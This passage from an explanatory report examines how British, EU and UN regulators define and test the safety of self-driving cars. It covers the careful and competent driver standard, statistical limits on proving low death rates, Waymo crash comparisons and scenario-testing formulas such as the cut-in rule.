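Industry groups support the standard but disagree on how closely the government should define it. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology, calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. techUK, which represents technology companies, argues that careful driving means different things in different places and that no single metric will suit every vehicle. It would prefer manufacturers to define and demonstrate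 the required level for each deployment under the UN rules.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have responded by early December. Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect, and the Department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### How the public understood the phrase

Before publishing the draft, the government commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that the share of participants who called the careful and competent driver a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards.

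Support grew once participants understood that the benchmark was well above the average driver, which the researchers had illustrated with a graph. Many had not read "careful and competent" that way. One participant thought half of British drivers already met the standard, while others in the same group placed it at the top 5%. Most drivers thought the majority of motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The 84 participants were not a representative sample, so the percentages are weak evidence about the country as a whole. But the workshops suggest that people who support the standard may have different levels of driving ability in mind.

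Participants also rarely accepted any excuse for the road incidents the researchers described, and thought that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. But RoSPA notes that even careful and competent drivers have momentary lapses, and so they do sometimes crash. A regulator who compares a self-driving car with real careful drivers will therefore accept some crashes that the public would regard as proof of failure.

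When participants were asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification, 16 chose real-world casualty data and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They did not want companies "marking their own homework". This distrust is a problem for techUK's proposal, even though an approval authority would check what the manufacturers submitted.

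### The argument for the standard

The government's case has four steps:

1. Human error contributes to most crashes.
2. Careful and competent drivers crash less than average drivers.
3. A fleet that drives as they do will make the roads safer.
4. A stricter standard would delay that improvement.

The Department for Transport supports the claim about human error with data from 2020, when error was a contributory factor in 88% of recorded collisions. RoSPA puts driver or rider error at 61% of injury collisions. The two figures may cover different kinds of mistake. Both leave out the crashes that drivers prevented, for example by noticing a wobbling cyclist or guessing that a van was about to pull out. A machine that never gets drunk or tired avoids some of the crashes people cause, but it could cause others if it is worse at such guesses.

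Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence described several ways this could happen. The Department's summary of their 80 replies, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), includes warnings that computing limits can cause lapses in a machine's attention, that cameras can work badly in poor weather and that a system may not recognise when it has misunderstood a scene. RoSPA adds that a car that follows rules rigidly might brake hard at an amber light and be hit by the car behind.

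Machine errors also repeat across a fleet, so a fleet that misjudges motorcycles endangers motorcyclists wherever it drives, whereas a human driver with the same flaw endangers only those on their own route. The Department accepts that self-driving cars may bring different risks and that zero collisions is unrealistic. Human error is therefore a good reason to expect large safety gains from automation, but not proof that a particular car will deliver them.

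Careful drivers are almost certainly safer than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. The size of the difference matters more, and it depends on how much of the driving those people do. Suppose bad drivers crash ten times as often per mile as careful ones. If they drive a tenth of all miles, the average crash rate is 1.9 times the careful rate, and a fleet that matched careful drivers would cut crashes by 47%. If they drive a fiftieth of the miles, it would cut them by 15%. A respondent to the call for evidence doubted whether anyone could identify careful and competent drivers in order to measure them.

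The step from careful driving to safer roads is the weakest. The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers, and roads will become safer. Human driving tests rely on a similar inference. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can assume the learner will stop for others, because people who recognise one pedestrian generally recognise the rest. But a machine might stop for every pedestrian in a test and still miss someone pushing a bicycle at dusk. RoSPA therefore wants regulators to examine how a system perceives its surroundings and handles uncertainty, as well as how it drives.

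Workshop participants pointed out that arriving without incident does not make someone a careful driver, since a speeding driver can be lucky for years. The researchers suggested that regulators may need to measure both behaviour and outcomes. That seems right, because tests can catch dangerous habits before anyone is hurt, while casualty data can reveal faults the testers did not think of.

Even a fleet that drives as safely as careful humans might not make the roads much safer. Crashes would stay about the same if the fleet mainly replaced careful drivers, but would fall a lot if it replaced people who would have driven home drunk. And if cheap rides led people to travel 50% further by car, a fleet with a 30% lower crash rate per mile would cause 5% more crashes than the traffic it replaced. This is why the Act's second aim, safer roads overall, adds something to the first.

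### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, makes the best-known argument against a strict standard. They compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of scenarios, varying how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some, the difference was hundreds of thousands of American lives.

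The British government's reasoning about delay may also count against its own standard of the careful and competent driver. A car could become safer than the average driver years before it matched a careful one, so if delay leads to deaths, waiting for the car to meet the careful standard would too. The Department uses delay to argue against a higher standard but not to argue for a lower one. It would need some other reason to choose the careful and competent driver, such as public trust or the idea that a machine should drive at least as well as the law expects of a person.

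Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against early deployment on the grounds that developers cannot know at launch that their cars are safer than human drivers, and that lives they hope to save later do not excuse careless driving now. He and the law professor William Widen proposed in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that a "computer driver" should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human one. Under this standard, if a computer driver ran a red light and injured someone, its manufacturer could not defend itself by citing the fleet's good average safety record.

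Uncertainty about how safe self-driving cars are at launch can cancel out their expected benefit. Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year. If self-driving cars took over a quarter of the driving, they would replace traffic that kills about 400 people a year. Cars that were 10% safer would save 40 lives a year, while cars that were 30% more dangerous would cause 120 more deaths. A regulator who thought there was a 75% chance of the safer cars and a 25% chance of the more dangerous ones should expect no net saving. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were 10% safer, but a regulator would be unsure of that at launch.

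But a regulator who could spot the dangerous cars within a few months and take them off the road would lose far fewer than 120 lives. Early approval is therefore much easier to defend if the first fleet is small and closely monitored.

RoSPA calls the careful and competent driver "a floor, not a ceiling" and supports a higher standard, though it accepts that this may delay the technology. Its main practical argument is that a serious early failure could also cause delay, by forcing regulators to suspend deployment and turning the public against the cars. In response to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, opponents of a higher standard warned that it would raise costs, deter new companies and perhaps produce cars so cautious that they provoke other motorists.

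The public may well side with RoSPA. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants wanted even ordinary cars to be much safer, and research by the consultancy DG Cities, which the Department cites, found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase support for self-driving cars. However, 92% of respondents in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, and the average guess was less than half the true figure. People who knew the real figure might be less willing to wait for self-driving cars, but they might also demand a bigger improvement in safety.

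### When total deaths fall but some groups are worse off

None of these arguments settles who should benefit. Suppose a self-driving fleet replaced all the human drivers in a region, with these results:

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 30 |
| Adults on foot | 25 | 17 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 16 |
| Children on foot | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

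The fleet is safer than the average driver and has a positive risk balance. Refusing it would mean 30 more deaths a year. But deaths rise by 60% among cyclists and 40% among children, and most of the people saved are inside the vehicles. Like people beneath a drone, the cyclists and children did not choose the new risk.

In principle, the careful and competent standard handles this case better than an average does. An examiner would fail a learner who drove well otherwise but kept failing to notice cyclists, and the fleet should fail too, provided that the testers discover the flaw. They may miss it if it appears only in low sun or heavy rain, and then it will emerge only when someone breaks down the casualty figures by type of road user.

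Self-driving cars could plausibly detect some groups of people less reliably than others. Respondents to the call for evidence worried that sensors might miss children because they are short, or fail to recognise wheelchair users and people who move in unusual ways. Of those who answered the question, 85% wanted the statement to include a principle on equality and fairness.

The Department for Transport agreed that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but the sixth principle in its draft is weaker. It covers only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and the draft does not explain what counts as disproportionate. If it means that one group's risk rises while everyone else's falls, the invented fleet would violate the principle. If it means that the harm is out of proportion to the benefit, ministers could decide that eight extra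 deaths among cyclists and children are acceptable because there would be 38 fewer among everyone else.

The German ethics commission was stricter on a related question. Its rules forbid offsetting victims against one another, and they bar those who create mobility risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. These rules are hard to apply to casualty figures for a whole fleet, because the commission wrote them for emergencies in which a crash is unavoidable. A ban on any increase in deaths for any group would also be hard to apply, because small numbers of deaths vary by chance from year to year.

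Death counts can also mislead about who is better off. If streets feel safer and cycling doubles, cyclists' deaths could rise by 60% even though each mile cycled had become 20% safer. If parents stop letting their children walk to school because they fear the cars, fewer children will die on foot, but the children will have lost the chance to walk. RoSPA counts giving up walking or cycling out of fear as a harm in itself. A regulator would therefore need to know how far each group travels, and whether the cars have changed that, before deciding whether a group had gained or lost.

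If the extra danger to cyclists and children proved real, a regulator could still approve the fleet but keep it off busy cycling routes and away from schools until the manufacturer fixed the fault. This would preserve much of the benefit for everyone else, and it is easy to justify if the restrictions work and the repair takes a few months. If the restrictions did not work and a repair was years away, the regulator would have to either expose cyclists and children to a risk they had not accepted or forgo saving a larger number of lives. The careful driver standard offers no way to weigh one against the other.

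## Whether a safety target can be shown to be met

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, and one of its footnotes suggests a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. This limit is ten times stricter than the hourly target for drones, which counts only people outside the operation, and it is hard to show that a car meets it.

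### The number in the footnote

The Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars already on European roads, and calls it "indicative". A manufacturer may use any other measure if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change the footnote.

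The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published guidance on applying the rule, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). Under it, the manufacturer chooses a human-driven service for comparison, such as taxis for a robotaxi or buses for a shuttle. It may measure safety by deaths per kilometre or per trip, injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts. If there are no data on a comparable service, it may rely on expert judgement. The approval authority still has to accept the argument, but two manufacturers could both pass with measures that cannot be compared with each other.

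Ciuffo and colleagues also warn that the figure reflects all current traffic, not only careful drivers, and that drivers in fatal crashes are especially unlikely to be typical careful drivers. A car that only just met the limit could therefore fall short of the careful and competent standard. The guidance suggests that manufacturers compensate by setting a more ambitious threshold, and says that tightening the threshold over time may be good practice.

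A limit per hour also allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre. Under a limit of one death per 10 million hours, a shuttle averaging 15 km/h could kill one person every 150 million kilometres, while a truck averaging 90 km/h could kill one every 900 million.

### How much driving it takes

If a fleet kills people at a steady average rate *r* per hour, the chance that it kills nobody in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to about 5% when *rT* reaches 3. A regulator who has seen no deaths can therefore use what statisticians call the rule of three:

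*Highest plausible death rate (95% confidence) = 3 ÷ hours driven without a death*

To support a limit of 10^-7 per hour, a fleet needs 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 km/h, which is plausible for a city, that is 900 million kilometres. A hundred test cars running ten hours a day would take 82 years. EU rules allow manufacturers to register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year under a small-series scheme. A manufacturer that added 1,500 at the start of every year, each running ten hours a day, would reach 30 million hours in just under three years, but the authority would have to approve the vehicles before they could accumulate those hours.

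A single death raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, and two deaths raise it to 63 million. Even a very safe car could easily be unlucky:

| True death rate of the car | Deaths expected in 30 million hours | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | 3 | 5% |
| Half the limit | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth of the limit | 0.3 | 74% |

A car twice as safe as the limit requires would fail this test almost four times out of five. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change during the test, but manufacturers regularly update the software. A strict regulator would restart the test after every major change.

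Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this problem well known in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone.

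### Three ways to need less driving

Ciuffo and colleagues describe three such methods, which manufacturers may combine. All three deal with cars that misjudge a situation or perceive it poorly even though nothing has broken. Established methods exist for hardware failures, but engineers have little experience estimating the risk from cyberattacks.

**Weighted simulation.** The manufacturer runs the software through many simulated scenarios, varying details such as speeds, distances and sensor noise. It then weights each result by how often the scenario occurs on real roads. An invented example shows how the sum works, and how it can go wrong:

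| Scenario | How often it occurs | Deaths per occurrence | Deaths per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in close ahead | Once in 10 hours | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| Someone is lying in an unlit road | Once in 1 million hours | 1 in 10 | 100 |

The EU figure allows 100 deaths per billion hours. If the manufacturer considers only the first two scenarios, the car seems more than three times safer than required. The third scenario uses up the whole allowance by itself, although a car might drive for a century without encountering it. The method therefore depends on a nearly complete list of scenarios, accurate frequencies and a realistic model of the car's weaknesses.

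Simulation can give regulators enough evidence to reject a very unsafe system without waiting for real crashes. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator told the software exactly where every object was, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors. This omission matters little when the estimated crash rate is already so high, but it would matter a great deal if the software had appeared safer than a human driver.

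A manufacturer can replay real journeys by taking complete recordings of its test cars' trips and simulating how a new version of the software would have driven them. This estimates how often the new version would have crashed and how badly. It also turns up near misses, which engineers can vary and add to the simulated scenarios. Because the recordings contain the real mix of situations, nobody has to guess how common each one is.

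Replay can mislead because people react to the car. If a cyclist in the recording braked because the old software edged forward, the cyclist will still brake in the replay when the new software waits, unless the simulator can predict what a real cyclist would have done. Replay also cannot create rare events, and even a million hours of recordings may not include anyone lying in the road.

**Splitting a failure into independent parts.** The last method uses only real driving. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and laser scanner both miss the person, and each sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. By the rule of three, testers can check each sensor's rate with 30,000 encounters without a miss. Checking the combined rate directly would take 300 million encounters without a joint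 miss.

The argument depends on the two sensors failing independently. If heavy rain blinds both, so that the scanner fails in 1% of the cases where the camera does, the car misses one pedestrian in a million. That is 100 times the calculated rate, and tests of each sensor alone would not reveal it. Testers would have to collect many camera failures and check how often the scanner failed too.

The guidance recommends backing up such estimates with qualitative arguments. This is sensible because each method replaces driving with an assumption that only more driving can fully check.

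### Evidence from the largest fleet

A manufacturer can also launch first and collect evidence of safety afterwards. Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated.

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison of the company's cars with human drivers, covering the first 56.7 million of those miles. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that American law requires it to file, and the human crash rates from police records in the same areas. They counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. *Where ADS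 Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to all 271.3 million miles. Serious-injury crashes, which include fatal ones, are now 95% lower than the human benchmark: about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any injury are 82% lower. The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash:

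| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Small choices in such studies can change the result. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. Without this correction, its cars would show 74% fewer such crashes than human drivers instead of 82% fewer. Critics can make a fleet look worse than it is by comparing its crashes per mile with the national number of crashes per mile, which is 1.9 per million. The national number counts each crash once, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The average American vehicle is in 3.3 crashes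 per million miles, so a fleet that was exactly average would look about 1.7 times as dangerous as human drivers.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of unreported crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with a human-driver benchmark matched by postal code. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Liability claims also partly indicate who was at fault, which Waymo's crash counts do not. But the claims study, like the crash study, relied on Waymo's own data and staff.

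In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published an independent check of Waymo's crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. To make the crashes comparable, the researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and that in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed slightly more often than people did.

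The study is limited because Waymo did not use freeways in that period and robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Empty cars probably explain only part of the gap, because Waymo finds a similar reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, and its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

These studies compare Waymo with human drivers in general or with drivers of newer cars, but not with careful and competent drivers. Waymo uses an attentive, sober driver as a model in its simulations, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and sober. The omission may not matter much for a fleet this far ahead of the average driver. If careful drivers had 47% fewer injury crashes than average, as in the earlier example with bad drivers on a tenth of the miles,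 Waymo would still have 66% fewer than the careful drivers. A fleet only 30% safer than average would do worse than those drivers.

### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The American death rate since 2014 has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have an 11–20% chance of at most one death over that distance, so a single death would leave the comparison inconclusive. The American average also includes fast rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for a city taxi service.

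Waymo is further from showing that it meets the EU figure. At an average speed of 30 km/h, its total distance comes to about 14.6 million hours of driving, less than half of the 30 million a fleet would need to show this even if it had no deaths.

The drop in serious injuries is good evidence that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, but it doesn't show how many fewer, because fatal crashes are not a fixed share of other crashes. Waymo has cut intersection crashes by 96% and rear-end crashes by only 48%, so its effect on deaths depends on which kinds of crash kill people. These results are also weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars, which have different sensors and software.

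### Why Britain refused a number

Some who advised the British government wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a record as good as that of the safest drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this in its June 2026 consultation. It cited the small size of early fleets and the difficulty of choosing a benchmark, since risk differs between types of road, local data are thin and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. It also objected that collision figures reveal a problem only after collisions have happened.

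A lagging measure counts harm that has already happened, such as deaths or insurance claims. A leading measure tracks something a regulator can observe earlier and that is expected to predict harm, such as near misses, traffic violations or performance in a driving test. The minister must decide whether to authorise a car before it has a record on British roads, so the decision must rest mainly on leading measures. But a regulator can confirm that leading measures predict harm only by checking them against lagging ones.

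The worry about benchmarks is justified because human crash rates vary widely between cities. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. A self-driving fleet with 3 per million miles would have 55% fewer than human drivers in San Francisco but 20% more than those in Los Angeles. A single national benchmark would be unfair to some operators and too easy for others, but a regulator could set one for each city, as Waymo's researchers do.

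The shortage of data is a weaker objection if the regulator counts injury crashes, which are more common than deaths. Suppose 100 cars each drive 50,000 miles in their first year, in places where human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's average benchmark. Human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would be very unlikely to have four or fewer, but it would have 15 or fewer about one year in five. A year of data from a small fleet can therefore show that it is far safer than average, but not that it is slightly safer, and can show almost nothing about deaths.

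The best argument for a numerical safety target is that nobody can enforce a standard without measuring against it. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission recommended a published standard against which regulators could measure safety, partly to give them grounds to act when a vehicle fell below it. The Department can already act against a car that runs red lights, because that breaks one of its draft principles. It would have more trouble acting against a fleet that obeys the rules but injures too many cyclists, because the manufacturer could reply that nobody had set a limit. The minister's yearly report on the fleet will need some benchmark anyway, and manufacturers would have fairer warning if the Department chose it before the cars arrived.

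A numerical safety target is also more useful for catching a bad fleet than for approving a good one. A fleet that just met the EU limit would average 0.1 deaths in its first million hours, and would have about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more. After two deaths in that time, a regulator would have strong grounds to suspend the fleet, long before the 30 million hours it would take to confirm that a fleet was safe. The regulator would sometimes suspend a fleet that met the limit, since among 50 such fleets there is about a 20% chance that at least one would have two or more deaths through bad luck. Two deaths should therefore trigger a suspension and an investigation, and the cars could return if the investigators found no fault.

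## Scenario testing

No manufacturer can show before approval how rarely its cars will kill people, so regulators also test how a car behaves in particular situations. EU and UN rules describe events such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road, and specify what the automated driving system must do. For some of these events, the rules also set a threshold beyond which a crash does not count as a system failure.

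### From a description to a test

The European Commission divides scenarios into three types. Nominal scenarios are ordinary situations, such as following a car that slows down. Critical scenarios call for emergency action. They include very unlikely events, as well as heavy rain or low sun that blinds a camera. Failure scenarios begin with a fault in the vehicle, such as a failed sensor.

A phrase like "another car cuts in" is too vague to test. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) describes how engineers make it exact in three stages, shown here with invented figures:

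| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario (words only) | A slower car cuts in from the next lane |
| Logical scenario (ranges) | It is 10–60 km/h slower, 5–60 metres ahead, and moves sideways at 0.5–1.5 metres per second |
| Concrete scenario (exact values) | It is 30 km/h slower, 8.3 metres ahead, and moves sideways at 1 metre per second |

The ranges come largely from recordings of real traffic. Engineers then choose exact values near the boundary between a safe outcome and a crash, where a test is most informative.

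The EU rule sets minimum tests, including keeping in lane, avoiding cyclists and stopping for an obstacle that appears when the car in front swerves. To pass a test for excessive caution, the car must not brake hard for a manhole cover or a small branch. Besides the overall comparison with human drivers, the manufacturer must show that the car adds no risk in any safety-relevant scenario. A fleet that killed more cyclists but fewer people in vehicles could pass the overall comparison and still fail in the cycling scenarios.

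### The cut-in rule

The most precise EU requirement concerns vehicles that cut in. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. The automated car must avoid a crash if, when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into its lane, the time to collision is greater than:

*v/(2b) + r + t/2*

Here *v* is the difference in speed, *b* is the car's maximum deceleration, *r* is the delay before it starts braking and *t* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. Removing a speed difference of *v* at full braking uses up *v*²/(2*b*) metres of the gap, and dividing by *v* converts that distance to *v*/(2*b*) seconds. The car keeps closing the gap at *v* during the delay, which adds *r*. Braking force averages about half its maximum while it builds up, which adds *t*/2.

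For most vehicles, the Commission assumes braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds. If passengers are standing or unbelted, it assumes only 2.4 m/s², with a build-up of 0.12 seconds. A difference of 60 km/h is 16.67 metres per second, so the two thresholds are:

- Belted passengers: 16.67/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds
- Standing passengers: 16.67/4.8 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 3.63 seconds

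The formula reproduces every threshold in the regulation's own table. The gaps in metres follow from them:

| Speed difference | Threshold, belted | Gap | Threshold, standing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m | 0.74 s | 2.1 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4.0 m | 1.32 s | 7.3 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.9 m | 1.90 s | 15.8 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m | 2.47 s | 27.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 19.5 m | 3.05 s | 42.4 m |
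| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 3.63 s | 60.5 m |

The table also shows which crashes regulators tolerate. If a car going 60 km/h slower cuts in 20 metres ahead, an automated car that brakes exactly as the formula assumes will still hit it with a speed difference of about 34 km/h, but will have met the requirement. If the gap is 28 metres, a crash would fail the requirement. Below the threshold, the automated car must still try to avoid a crash unless the manufacturer can show that switching to reducing the harm is safer.

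The allowance for standing passengers shifts risk from them to people in other cars. With a gap of 40 metres, a shuttle braking gently would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 36 km/h, whereas one braking at 6 m/s² would stop closing the gap with nearly 13 metres to spare. The allowance is hard to reconcile with another clause in the same regulation, which forbids prioritising the lives of people inside the vehicle over those outside it. The likely defence is that people in the other car have belts and airbags, while standing passengers have neither. The Commission expects the shuttle to brake at 6 m/s² for pedestrians and cyclists, who are also unprotected, even when passengers are standing.

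The thresholds apply in all weather, but only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. On ice, a car may be able to brake at only 2 m/s², so a manufacturer would probably have to exclude ice from the car's operational design domain.

The rules for people crossing the road also allow some crashes. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at 5 km/h or less, and any cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h or less. Because 5 km/h is a walking pace, this requirement does not cover a child who runs. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could hit a child at 30 km/h and still pass. A careful driver would often have slowed down before reaching the van. The regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" around hidden pedestrians but sets no numerical standard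 for it.

### A careful driver in numbers

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, with a driver ready to take over. The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the speed limit for these systems from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. Its cut-in formula is the same as the EU's, except that it allows 0.35 seconds instead of 0.25 for the delay and build-up together. This difference changes the result in the concrete scenario above, where the time to collision is one second. That is above the EU threshold of 0.94 seconds, so the car must avoid the crash, but below the UN threshold of 1.04 seconds, so a lane-keeping system need not.

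Where the formula does not apply, the 2021 text requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. Its guidance gives that driver specific reactions:

| | Automated car (EU cut-in rule) | Careful driver (UN guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when | The other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane | The other vehicle is 37.5 cm off the centre of its own lane |
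| Delay before braking | 0.1 s | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s to react |
| Time to full braking | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 6 m/s² | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

The modelled driver reacts more slowly than the machine but notices the danger earlier and brakes harder. Suppose the driver is closing at 30 km/h on a car 1.8 metres wide, which drifts sideways at 1 metre per second from a lane 3.5 metres wide. By the same formula, the driver needs 2.0 seconds from the moment the drift becomes noticeable. About 0.8 seconds after that moment, the other car is 30 centimetres into the driver's lane. The driver can therefore avoid a collision only if it is then at least 1.2 seconds away, so both the EU and UN formulas require more of the machine than of the human.

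If the other car drifts at half that speed, the driver has twice as long to notice and can cope with less than half a second remaining. The formulas are then more lenient than the human standard, because they don't account for the warning that a slow drift gives. The careful-driver requirement in the 2021 text fills this gap, which is a good reason to have both the formulas and the requirement.

The model's reliability depends on its data. Its reaction time, time to judge a risk and allowance for normal drifting all come from Japanese research, though the regulation applies in dozens of countries. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a Joint Research Centre paper, the regulation offers two models for distinguishing preventable from unpreventable crashes in three kinds of motorway event. The 2021 guidance lists these events as a car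 cutting in, a car leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car braking suddenly.

### Foreseeable and preventable

The driver model gives substance to a broader rule in UNECE's regulation: the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association turns this phrase into four categories, each with its own consequence:

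| | A careful driver could prevent it | A careful driver could not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The system must avoid the crash; any crash shows that it is not safe enough | The system must reduce the harm |
| Unforeseeable | Engineers learn from the crash and improve the system | Insurance and similar schemes deal with the harm |

To decide what is preventable, the association simulates a driver who is always alert and never hesitates. It uses traffic records, physics and legal limits to decide what is foreseeable. For example, fog might count as foreseeable only down to a visibility of 50 metres, because authorities close the road below that. Common traffic violations by other people also count.

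Fault under this test therefore differs from fault in traffic law. A motorist who cuts in without signalling may be legally to blame, but the automated car still fails if a careful driver would have braked in time. This is stricter than requiring only that the car never cause an at-fault crash, which British law reformers had considered. The test is also lenient in one way, because a machine is not at fault for a crash that a careful human would have had, even if its faster reactions could have prevented it. The association points out that courts commonly judge criminal negligence by the ability of an ordinary driver. That explains the human benchmark, but it is a weak reason to excuse a machine from using abilities it has.

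The association also leaves out situations in which danger is only developing, such as driving behind a vehicle whose load looks likely to fall. It argues that nobody can set a uniform test for such cases, and that manufacturers should compete on how well they handle them. But keeping back from a loose load is much of what people mean by careful driving. A test that begins when the load falls measures how quickly the car reacts, but not whether it had kept its distance.

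### Where scenarios come from

Engineers can derive scenarios by analysis or find them in data. The Japanese framework starts by analysing what could disrupt each part of driving: perceiving the road, deciding what to do, and controlling the vehicle. For the traffic around the car, it combines four kinds of road layout with the actions of the car and a nearby vehicle. This gives 58 possible combinations, from a vehicle braking ahead on a straight road to one turning across the car's path at a junction. The association checks the list against German, American and Japanese accident records for missing scenarios.

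Data-driven methods instead sort recorded journeys and crashes into types. They capture events that experts might never think of, but only if someone recorded them. The association adds that public recordings mostly contain images and vehicle paths, which rarely show what caused a sensor error. The two methods complement each other because analysis can supply the structure and data can supply realistic speeds, distances and frequencies.

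Coverage is the extent to which a set of scenarios represents what the car could meet within its operational design domain, and it can be measured in several ways. The 58 combinations may cover every way one vehicle can obstruct another, but they add a third vehicle only for cases such as the car ahead swerving to avoid it, and each could happen in sunshine, fog or snow. A set of scenarios can also represent 99.9% of driving time and still omit rare dangers such as a person lying in an unlit road. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend describing scenarios in layers, such as the road, the weather and other people's behaviour, and then combining items from each layer. They leave the manufacturer to supply the list of items and an indicator of how much it covers, so a claim of "full coverage" means little unless the authority examines the list.

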